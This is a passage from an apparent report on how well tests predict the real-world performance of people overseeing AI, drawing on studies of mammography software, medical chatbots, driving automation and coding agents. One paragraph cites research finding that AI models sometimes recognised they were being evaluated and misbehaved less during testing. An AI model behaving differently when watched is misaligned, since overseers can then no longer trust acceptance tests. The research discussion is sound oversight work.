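Auditors already use checklists for product safety, and a small company can afford them. But Langer and colleagues point out that the number of possible items is endless. An auditor could ask about the overseer's qualifications, the length of shifts or many other working conditions, each in more or less detail. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the assessment. Above all, a company may satisfy the checklist without having effective oversight.

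Trials measure effectiveness directly, but specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction must plan them and interpret the results. A finding from one hospital may not apply to another, let alone a bank. A new version of the system or new staff may require another trial. Langer and colleagues add that reliable conclusions often need several studies, so standards may have to draw on meta-analyses instead of a single local test.

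The work this takes depends heavily on the task. In the earlier calculation, 25 operators had to face six errors each to support a 5% bound on the miss rate. If the operators are doctors reading scans, and a tenth of the scans contain planted errors, each doctor reads 60 scans. At 100 scans per working day, the whole trial takes about 15 days of doctors' time, plus the specialists' work. A hospital group could pay for that before buying a tool for all its sites. For the supervised car, testing first failures takes 59 drivers. Each has to drive without incident for perhaps half a day before the failure, for a total of about 30 working days.

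Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with trials, for instance by running a trial when a checklist gives no sufficiently clear result. But a checklist can clearly show that a stop button exists without showing whether people press it in time, and that clear result would not trigger a trial. It seems better to use the checklist to reject systems, so that an auditor who finds no override can stop there and save the cost of a trial. If all the items are in place, a trial should follow wherever effective oversight depends on what people notice or do, and where a missed error could cause serious harm.

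Even a well-run trial needs a standard for right and wrong. Langer and colleagues note that such a standard is hard to set for fairness, because fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy all of them at once. They also warn that, without concrete standards, virtually any form of oversight could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications made up afterwards. For example, a company whose staff caught only half of the planted errors could claim that no one could expect better. The auditor can prevent this by requiring the company to state in writing, before the trial, which errors its staff must catch, how many they may miss and why that number is acceptable.

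## Studies that compare test results with real use

Staff who catch the agreed share of planted errors in a trial may do better or worse at work. To find out, researchers have to measure the same people or system both in a test and in use. Research on driving simulators distinguishes two levels of agreement. A test has *absolute validity* if it gives the same numbers as real use, and *relative validity* if it puts the options in the same order. For example, drivers of the supervised car might take back control in a simulator after four seconds with one warning and six with another, but take a second longer with each on the road. The simulator results would correctly show which warning is better, but drivers given that warning would meet a 4.5-second limit in the simulator and miss it on the road.

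Most of the evidence comes from breast screening. Screening services record each radiologist's decisions and later learn which women had cancer, so researchers can score radiologists' performance in tests and in real screening by the same standard.

### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, had nine experienced radiologists judge mammograms in a laboratory study. Each radiologist saw some images they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with a common set that none of the nine had read there. The radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic, and their performance had varied less between them. A hospital that used such a laboratory test to screen out weak readers might therefore reject people who do well at work.

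The low stakes of a laboratory study are one possible explanation. But Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that readers also had different information in the clinic and the laboratory. Some of the clinical readings used software that marks suspicious areas, and the laboratory readings did not. An earlier comparison had a similar flaw, because readers in the clinic had extra images.

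Soh and colleagues removed this difference by giving each of ten Australian experts a set of 200 examinations that the expert had read in earlier years. Some experts read their set twice, at least four months apart, once in their usual workplace and once in a laboratory. The others read theirs in a laboratory without the women's older mammograms. This time the test scores were higher than the clinical scores. The rise in overall accuracy was statistically significant in four of the 15 comparisons, and no comparison showed a significant fall.

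The way Soh and colleagues chose the cases may explain part of the rise. They designed each set to contain ten cancers the reader had found in the clinic and ten the reader had missed, which fixed the clinical detection rate at 50%. A reader who misses a visible cancer once may well see it the next time, so the rate would tend to rise on a second reading even if the test conditions made no difference. Five other experts who read one of these sets in the laboratory typically found 70% of the cancers. Soh and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including close scrutiny by the researchers and the unusually high share of cancers.

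In one study, scores were lower in the laboratory than in real use, and in the other they were higher, so a buyer cannot apply a standard correction to a test result.

Soh and colleagues also measured how well the individual decisions agreed, using a statistic called Kendall's *W*. It came to 0.72 and 0.73 when the readers had the older images and 0.69 when they did not. For two sets of ratings,

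*W* = (1 + *r*) / 2

where *r* is the rank correlation, so a *W* of 0.5 means no correlation at all, and 0.72 means a correlation of only 0.44. That looks poor until one compares it with the experts who read the same set twice in the same laboratory. Their *W* was 0.77, a correlation of 0.54. Most of the disagreement between test and clinic was therefore ordinary inconsistency, which would also appear between one working day and the next.

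### Ranking people and products

A health service that only wants to know which readers need more training needs a test with relative validity. In *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, Chen, James and colleagues (2019) compared the test scores of 447 readers in the British screening programme with three years of their real results. They divided the readers into four groups by how many cancers they found at work and how many women they recalled for further examination. The readers with high detection rates scored significantly higher on the test than those who found few cancers and recalled many healthy women.

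The groups ranked in the same order on the test as at work, but the relationship was weak. The published test statistic implies that the four groups account for about 4% of the variation in test scores. A low score may justify offering a reader a course, but it is very weak evidence that that reader misses cancers at work.

*Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* reports a stronger link in a smaller sample of 41 readers. Readers who found more of the cancers in the test also improved their real detection rate more around that time, with a correlation of 0.69. The correlation is with improvement, not with the level a reader reached. Readers who were worse at clearing healthy women in the test also tended to improve more, so some of them may simply have become more willing to recall women.

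Tests can also fail to show which product is better. A large trial in the United States and Canada (DMIST) found that digital mammography was better than film for some groups of women. *Accuracy of Soft-Copy Digital Mammography versus That of Screen-Film Mammography* (Hendrick, Cole and colleagues, 2008) describes a second study, in which radiologists reread images from the trial. This study was designed to detect differences as large as those the trial had been planned around, but it found no significant difference between digital and film for any of three manufacturers' systems, even in the groups for which the trial had found one. A hospital relying only on the second study would have seen no reason to replace its film equipment.

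### Computer-aided mammography

Hospitals in the United States bought software to mark suspicious areas on mammograms long before they knew how it affected screening. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes how this happened. The FDA approved the software in 1998. Early laboratory studies in its favour measured how many cancers it marked on selected mammograms, but not what radiologists did with the marks. In 2002, public insurance began to pay more for mammograms read with the software. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, and the yearly cost exceeded $400 million.

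Later laboratory studies did include the radiologist. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, published in 2003, tested 19 radiologists on 120 old mammograms that had been passed as normal. In 31 of these cases, the woman developed cancer before her next screening. With the software, 17 of the 19 found more of the cancers, but all 19 recalled more women.

In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), Joshua Fenton and colleagues followed 43 screening facilities, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection software during the study. At those seven, radiologists recalled more healthy women, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. The radiologists also found a somewhat larger share of cancers, but chance could explain that increase. Lehman and colleagues later compared digital mammograms read between 2003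 and 2009, 495,818 with the software and 129,807 without it.

| Study | Cancers recalled, without → with software | Healthy women recalled, without → with software | *d′*, without → with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 2003 | 32.2% → 42.1% | 16.9% → 23.9% | 0.50 → 0.51 |
| Practice, Fenton | 80.4% → 84.0% | 9.8% → 12.8% | 2.15 → 2.13 |
| Practice, Lehman | 87.3% → 85.3% | 8.6% → 8.4% | 2.51 → 2.43 |

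The last column gives *d′*, calculated from the two columns before it, so here *d′* measures the ability to tell women with cancer from women without it. The laboratory values are low because earlier readers had already missed these cancers.

The absolute rates in the laboratory were nothing like those in practice, but the essential finding was the same in the laboratory study and in Fenton's figures. The software made radiologists more willing to recall women but no better at deciding whom to recall. Anyone who looked only at the ten-point rise in detection would have expected a benefit that did not occur in practice.

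Even the extra recalls no longer appear in Lehman's data. Radiologists may have learned over the years to ignore the marks, although leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results. They had good reason to ignore them, because the marks rarely led to an additional cancer. In the laboratory, the 19 radiologists looked at about 110 marks for each additional cancer they found. In practice, where cancer is rare, Lehman and colleagues estimate 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer, even under the most optimistic assumptions about the software.

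The software may also have done some harm. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it, the detection rate was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this is a subgroup, but the result is consistent with an earlier reader study in which radiologists more often dismissed a visible abnormality when the software had failed to mark it. Neither Fenton nor Lehman assigned the software at random, so differences between facilities could account for some of the results, but those differences are unlikely to hide a large benefit in so many mammograms.

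### A trial inside the screening service

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a newer AI system in the screening service itself, so its results did not have to be extrapolated from laboratory to clinic. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. The AI system sent each mammogram to one or two readers and marked suspicious findings.

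The main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, but it rules out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set beforehand.

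AI-supported screening found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. By the same formula, *d′* rises from 2.81 to 3.03, so AI support, unlike the older software, made the service better at telling women with cancer from women without it. It also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

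*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an earlier analysis of 80,033 women, in which AI-supported screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading detected 5.1. Even with that many women, the difference was still just within what chance could produce. Few buyers could run an acceptance test that large.

MASAI cannot show whether laboratory tests predict performance in use, because it compares two ways of working within the same service. Several factors besides the place of testing could also explain why MASAI succeeded and the older software failed. MASAI's software was newer, it organised the work as well as marking images, and the comparison was with two readers, whereas American radiologists usually read alone. The trial does provide an absolute rate for the people and the AI together, under the conditions in which they will continue to work. A hospital in another country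 with different equipment or less experienced readers would still have to show that the rate applies there.

The trial also does not show that the radiologists had calibrated trust. The combined result could come from radiologists who corrected many of the AI's errors or from an AI that made few. If a new version became worse at finding one kind of cancer, the hospital could not tell from the 80.5% whether its radiologists would notice.

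### Members of the public with a language model

Suppliers of language models usually test the model alone, on examination questions or written cases. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues compared such results with those of people using the models. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked which conditions might be responsible and what level of care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. Each person used one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever sources they would normally use.

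On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition more often, in about 47% of cases, and chose the right level of care about as often as the people who used the models.

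The conversations suggest why the models' knowledge did not always reach participants' answers. Participants often left out symptoms that mattered, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds of the conversations. Even when a model did mention one, many participants did not include it in their answer, because they had to pick it out from several suggestions. Improving the models' medical knowledge would do little to fix either problem.

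Bean's participants were acting out a written case, so the study was itself a test. Real patients feel their own symptoms and have more reason to describe them fully, but they may also be frightened or in pain. The models in the study are also now old. Even with these differences, the 94.9% is not a usable estimate of what a patient with a chatbot will achieve. The models' scores on examination questions did not predict the failures either.

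*ChatBench* (2025) found a similar gap in other subjects. It compared how well people alone, AI models alone, and people using a model answered benchmark questions. In some cases, people using a model did better than people alone but worse than the model alone. Large differences between two models could also shrink once people used them, so a buyer may pay for a higher benchmark score that doesn't help its staff.

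The model's accuracy on a question only weakly predicted how much it helped people with that question. The correlation was 0.27 when people answered first and then consulted the model, and 0.26 when they consulted it straight away, so accuracy explained about 7% of the variation in each case. A formula that combined the accuracy of people working alone with that of the model working alone predicted their joint accuracy better, but left at least 60% of the variation unexplained. A buyer therefore cannot work out how well people and the model will perform together by testing each separately.

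### Simulated users

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this too. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were poor predictors of where people failed.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using a benchmark in which an AI agent deals with airline or shop customers, normally played by a language model. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customers in the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and gave all their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they changed course without objecting, whereas people pushed back. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulators than with people. Simulators also rated the agent higher than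 people did, and more capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

Some simulators came close to people on one measure. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rates within each group. Separate groups of people differed from each other by an average of 8.1 percentage points. GPT-4o, the best simulator on this measure, differed from people by 9.6 points, and the worst in the main results differed by 22. But GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's communication style, compared with 87.4 between groups of people. A simulator can thus roughly reproduce a success rate while behaving quite unlike a customer. It may be adequate for estimating how many bookings the agent will complete, but not for finding out whether customers notice that the agent has booked the wrong date.

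*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study of the same benchmark's shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that the agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The simulated users were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American English. A company in Delhi that relied on them would take a larger risk than one in Boston, and would have to test with its own customers to learn how large.

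### An eye-screening tool in Thai clinics

In the cases so far, people's decisions made real use differ from the test, but lighting and internet connections can also do this. Google developed a tool that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, from photographs of the retina. In tests, it was more than 90% accurate, which its developers compared to the accuracy of a human specialist. A large validation study used 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them clear enough to grade.

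For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the eye-screening tool in 11 Thai clinics. Before they had the tool, nurses typically emailed normal-looking images to a specialist in batches and waited one to two weeks for an answer. The tool could respond within minutes, but it rejected images below a certain quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the tool rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's report on the study. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections delayed the rest. One nurse said the clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of one morning.

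The tool's accuracy remained high in the national programme. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that it was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease in a study of 7,651 patients. Specialists checked every image as a precaution, so this was not yet routine use without human review.

Both results can be true because they have different denominators. Accuracy on clear photographs leaves out the patients for whom the tool has no answer. If a tool gives no answer for 20% of patients and is right about 95% of the others, it gives a correct answer to 76% of the people who came to be screened. A hospital that tests the scan-reading tool should count unanswered cases in the same way and run the test on its own scanners at a busy time of day.

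The problem affected one image in five, so even a small trial of 15 patients in an ordinary clinic would very probably have revealed it. The original tests missed it because they did not include the clinic.

### Taking back control in a simulator and on the road

For the supervised car, the most important comparison is between a simulator and real traffic. In *Transition to manual*, Alexander Eriksson, Victoria Banks and Neville Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers in a simulator took to take back control from automation, and compared this with results from Tesla drivers on public roads. They found enough agreement to recommend simulators for research on such handovers.

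The handovers were not urgent, however, and drivers could take the wheel when they were ready. Buyers of supervised cars worry most about a driver who has seconds to react after an hour of nothing happening. Researchers cannot block a car's camera in real traffic to see how long an unsuspecting driver takes to notice, so the test in which 59 drivers each faced one unexpected failure has no direct counterpart on the road. Simulator results for emergencies therefore rely partly on extrapolation from calmer situations. The simulator is safer to use for choosing between two warnings than for certifying that drivers will react within a given number of seconds.

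Drivers know that a simulator cannot hurt them, and some AI models can also recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by OpenAI and Apollo Research in September 2025, reports that models sometimes recognised that they were being evaluated and then misbehaved less. In an acceptance test of such a model, both the model and the person watching it may therefore behave differently than they would in real use.

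### Which findings carried over

Rankings and the direction of an effect carried over from tests to real use more often than exact rates did. A test is therefore reasonably useful for choosing between two training courses or two alarm designs when the difference is large, but choosing between two products with almost the same score is close to guessing. The results for the British readers show that a test rank is a poor guide to how one person will perform in practice, and the digital mammography study shows that a laboratory test can miss a difference that exists in practice.

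Absolute rates measured in tests did not reliably match those in real use, and the errors went in both directions. The radiologists in Gur's study performed better in practice than in the laboratory, while people using language models did much worse than the models did when tested alone. Only measurement in the service where the system is used, as in MASAI, gives a rate that the buyer can use directly, and that rate applies only to that service.

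A buyer can act most confidently on findings of gross failure, but a test can find these failures only if it includes what causes them. If people using a chatbot score 60 percentage points lower than the chatbot does alone, they are unlikely to close that gap at home. A test without ordinary users could not have found that failure, and one without ordinary clinics missed the problem of rejected photographs.

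This evidence comes from a small number of comparisons. In 2013, Soh and colleagues could cite only three earlier studies that compared mammography tests with clinical readings, and mammography is the best-studied case. None of the comparisons here measured whether people who catch a given share of an AI's errors in a test catch the same share at work, which is what a buyer of human oversight most wants to know. To measure that, someone has to find the errors that operators accepted. Screening services can do this because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent within a few years, but a bank that rejects a sound loan application on an AI's bad advice never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

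## Observation of systems in use over months

A test that matches the first day of real use may not match use months later. Suppose the hospital's scan-reading tool errs in one case in 1,000 and a doctor reads 100 scans a day. The doctor will encounter an error about once every ten working days. After a year, the doctor's trust is based on about 25,000 results, nearly all correct. By then the doctor may spend less time on each scan and be out of practice at finding bleeds without help. The hospital may also have given each doctor more scans because the tool saves time.

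These changes develop only over weeks or months of use, so a test of a few hours cannot detect them. Researchers have instead observed drivers, doctors, programmers and child-welfare staff who used automation in their ordinary lives and jobs.

### A month with partial automation

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues observed ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 for a month. Much like the supervised car, its Pilot Assist function controls speed, following distance and steering, while the driver has to keep watching the road. Drivers counted as disengaged when they handled a phone or the car's electronics, or took both hands off the wheel. The longer they used Pilot Assist, the more often they disengaged.

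The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit that ran the study with MIT, later found errors in how analysts had coded the videos. The correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) says that drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. A later analysis of the same drivers found that the odds of hands-off driving were about ten times those at the beginning, and 17 times those when they drove manually.

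That later analysis comes from Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, who added 19 drivers to the original ten. They compared the first two weeks with the last two, looked only at highway driving, and also counted eating, grooming and similar activities as distraction. The original drivers are group A:

| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist | Distracted, driving manually | Distracted, with Pilot Assist | Both hands off, with Pilot Assist |
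|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6 → 1.0 | 12.1% → 16.8% | 5.7% → 18.8% | 0.5% → 6.2% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4 → 0.6 | 12.8% → 9.6% | 7.4% → 24.7% | 0.1% → 0.0% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0 → 7.9 | 15.2% → 18.7% | 31.8% → 33.7% | 1.5% → 2.0% |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B spent less time distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the last two weeks they spent more. An assessor who had tested them only in the first two weeks might have concluded that the automation helps drivers concentrate. Rankings usually carry over from tests to real use better than absolute rates do, but here the ranking of driving with and without Pilot Assist reversed within a month.

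The evidence is thin, however. Group B's last figure for Pilot Assist comes from about 36 minutes of driving by ten people, who were distracted for about nine of those minutes, so a few long distractions could have produced it. In group A, chance could explain the increase in distraction with Pilot Assist, but is unlikely to explain the increase in hands-off driving. All three groups also drove less with Pilot Assist in the second half. If cautious drivers stopped using it, the later figures mainly describe drivers who trusted it.

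Drivers in group C were distracted about a third of the time from the start. They drove more on highways, and their training emphasised the benefits of the automation. Their cars had also received two software updates that the first group's cars lacked. Reagan and colleagues could not separate the effects of these differences. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest in the published version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, that people who drive a lot on roads where the system works well may become distracted sooner. A delivery company's drivers probably resemble group C, so a trial of a week or two might be long enough to observe distraction in them but not in occasional users.

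More distraction leaves fewer drivers ready to intervene when needed, but it does not necessarily lead to more crashes, because the car keeps steering while the driver looks away.

### Learning when the alarm sounds

One remedy is to have the car monitor the driver. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) observed how 14 people new to partial automation adapted to such monitoring during a month with a Tesla Model 3. If the car detected no turning force on the steering wheel, it showed a silent reminder. If the driver did not respond, it added sounds, then slowed down and switched off the automated steering for the rest of the trip.

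| Week | Silent reminders only, per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts, per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

The share of time that drivers had no hands on the wheel around the silent reminders was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. Drivers also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, and they took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do something else before the car alerted them. A company that counted only the escalated alerts would wrongly think its drivers had become more attentive.

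The count of silent reminders understates the change. In week 1, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the alerts, which can happen because a resting hand may not produce enough force for the sensor. By week 4, the share had fallen to 43%, so the same number of reminders would have included more that began with no hand on the wheel.

Averages also hide differences between drivers. The car locked drivers out of the automated steering 16 times, and 12 of those lockouts involved the same person. An acceptance test with a handful of drivers could easily miss such a person, or include one and make the whole fleet look dangerous.

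Mueller and colleagues examined behaviour only around alerts, usually from ten seconds before to ten seconds after, so their figures do not describe whole trips. The figures also do not show whether behaviour had settled by week 4. The drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car, as drivers in an acceptance test would be.

### Doctors who work without AI again

People may also lose the skills they need to check a machine or to work without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four centres in Poland had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at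 least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before their centres introduced the AI. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they performed without it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, so beginners' mistakes are unlikely to explain the drop.

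The main objection is that the study had no control group of centres that never received the AI, so nobody can tell how the detection rate would have changed without it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex, but something else may have changed at the same time. Workload is an obvious candidate, because the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and doctors find less when they are hurried.

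In the examinations with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved earlier without it. If the AI helped at all, something other than its absence must have lowered detection in the second period, perhaps the workload or a healthier group of patients. This smaller difference could be due to chance, so it also weakens the case for lost skill but doesn't refute it.

Even if the AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma, but the doctors could have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen. Testing them on recorded examinations before and after the AI is introduced could help distinguish lost skill from reduced attention. If they still find the adenomas when told to search carefully, the problem is attention, and a reminder may help more than retraining. Introducing the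 AI at some centres months later than at others would provide the missing control group.

The study shows buyers that a doctor's unaided performance at acceptance may not last. It also gives them a reason to measure that performance before the AI arrives, since nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Companies that supply AI agents can observe far more people than any of these studies included. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, users must approve each action, but they can instead approve all actions automatically and interrupt the agent when they disagree with what it is doing.

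Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of *turns* compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, instead emphasises that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

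Neither reading follows from the figures. Suppose the agent goes wrong in one turn out of ten. A developer who interrupts 54% of the bad turns and 4% of the good ones interrupts 9% of all turns. So does a developer who interrupts 9% of turns at random. The first developer interrupts six times as many bad turns as the second, but an evaluator could not tell them apart from a log of interruptions.

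Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In Anthropic's sample, only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to continue alone. Anthropic had its model Claude classify these reasons, and its staff could not check the conversations by hand for privacy reasons.

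Users also selected themselves. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable, or disliked supervising it, had probably left before reaching that number. The higher rate of automatic approval may therefore partly reflect who stayed rather than how individuals changed. A company that requires all its programmers to use the agent will also employ the kind of people who would have left.

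People may intervene less often because an AI agent has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But people who stop paying attention would also intervene less, so the number of interventions has to be compared with the number of errors.

### How developers say they oversee agents

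Interviews can show what people do when they are not approving actions. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents for professional work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning the task with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

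The developers put most of their effort into planning and review. They rarely watched the agent in real time, and most never actively read its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small. Developers had divided large jobs into pieces that the agent could finish quickly and that they could test separately.

This partly supports the idea that oversight can move elsewhere instead of disappearing. A developer who spends half an hour limiting what the agent may delete has less need to approve each deletion, but approval logs do not record that half hour. An acceptance test could not fully reproduce this kind of work either, because some of it continues during use. One developer described constantly improving a file of instructions for the agent. On the first day, that file would contain few of the lessons that later make it useful.

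The reviews themselves were less reassuring. Many developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing software tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

Each shortcut saves time and works as long as its assumption holds. Passing tests are good evidence if the tests cover what the customer needs, but they cannot reveal a requirement that nobody tested for. The last shortcut is the most worrying, because people check least where they are least able to recognise a mistake. One developer had delivered a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and found that the code "looked legit".

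Practice varied widely. One developer approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The same person may therefore have good reason to approve everything in one session and nothing in the next. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 with experienced users at well-funded companies, who may have described their own work too favorably. The interviews did not measure how often users missed errors.

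### Telling complacency from better monitoring

Detecting complacency requires knowing which of the agent's actions were wrong. An employer could have a reviewer grade a random sample of turns without seeing whether the developer had interrupted them. From the grades and the record of interruptions, the employer could then calculate *H* and *F*, here the shares of bad and good turns that the developer interrupted. If approvals fall while *H* stays the same or rises, monitoring has probably become better directed. If *H* falls, people are missing a larger share of the bad turns.

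The employer should compare similar tasks done with the same version of the agent, because experienced users tend to attempt harder tasks, on which the agent errs differently. It should also count an error as caught if the developer found it in the later review before it caused harm. Otherwise, a developer who prefers to check finished work would look careless. For an irreversible action, such as deleting a customer's database, the employer should count only a check made beforehand.

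Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose signs of declining attention that are easier to measure. One is that people spend no more time on complicated work than on simple work, and another is that they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They also suggest tracking whether people disagree with the agent less often over time, but a decline in disagreement, like one in interruptions, is ambiguous because the agent may have improved.

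Such observation takes longer than a normal acceptance test. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later report by Anthropic, so a two-hour trial covers about a tenth of one week's average use.

### The actions nobody can list

Mitchell and colleagues argue that longer tests would not be enough either. Agents are useful because they can handle new tasks without step-by-step instructions, but this also means that nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions, or all the ways they might fail, before deployment. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people have to judge while an agent is running whether its actions are appropriate.

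There are indeed too many possible sequences of actions to list. An agent that chooses among 20 actions at each of 30 steps has 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, possible sequences, and real agents have many more options. But an assessor does not always need a list. The formal proof for the supervised car covered every possible trip by checking five modes instead of individual trips. Likewise, if the operating system prevents an agent from writing outside one folder, the rule holds for every sequence of actions, including ones nobody has imagined.

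Testing an agent on a random sample of tasks can put an upper bound on how often it fails, even if the assessor sees only a tiny fraction of what it could do. However, the sample has to resemble later use, and no one can draw a representative sample of tasks that users have not thought of yet. People invent new uses for an agent after they get it, and they give it harder tasks as they come to trust it.

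A test before deployment can therefore support claims about fixed limits and a known range of tasks, but these claims weaken as use moves outside that range. Human supervision may not fill the gap. Mitchell and colleagues describe *approval fatigue*, in which people who receive one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. An agent may also produce information faster than anyone can review it.

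Mitchell and colleagues make the broader claim that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight needs. This is plausible and fits Budzyń's results, but the direct evidence about agents is weak. They cite the interviews with developers as a sign that the ability to oversee is declining. The developers were interviewed only once, so the interviews show that they use shortcuts, but not that they checked more carefully a year earlier.

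### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

Long use does not always lead people to follow a machine blindly. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County in the United States decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that summarises hundreds of pieces of administrative data in a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that some scores were wrong because database queries had returned zeros in place of information about the families.

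De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to study oversight in real work. They recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with those staff had seen. Staff changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. This was true even for the highest-risk group, in which a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

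The screeners could do this because they heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which were still correct. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) likewise attributes the better decisions to this access and to the freedom staff had to use what they found. A worker who saw a low score for a family with a long history in the records had reason to distrust the score. The county also did not expect staff to follow the score every time, since it measured only some of what mattered.

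Access to evidence is not always enough, since the Greek teachers could see which answers were correct and still left many unfair grades in place. One difference is that the screeners were doing their usual job, with a full case in front of them, and the hotline had made these decisions without a score before it adopted the tool. A newcomer who has never judged a case without the score might be less willing to contradict it.

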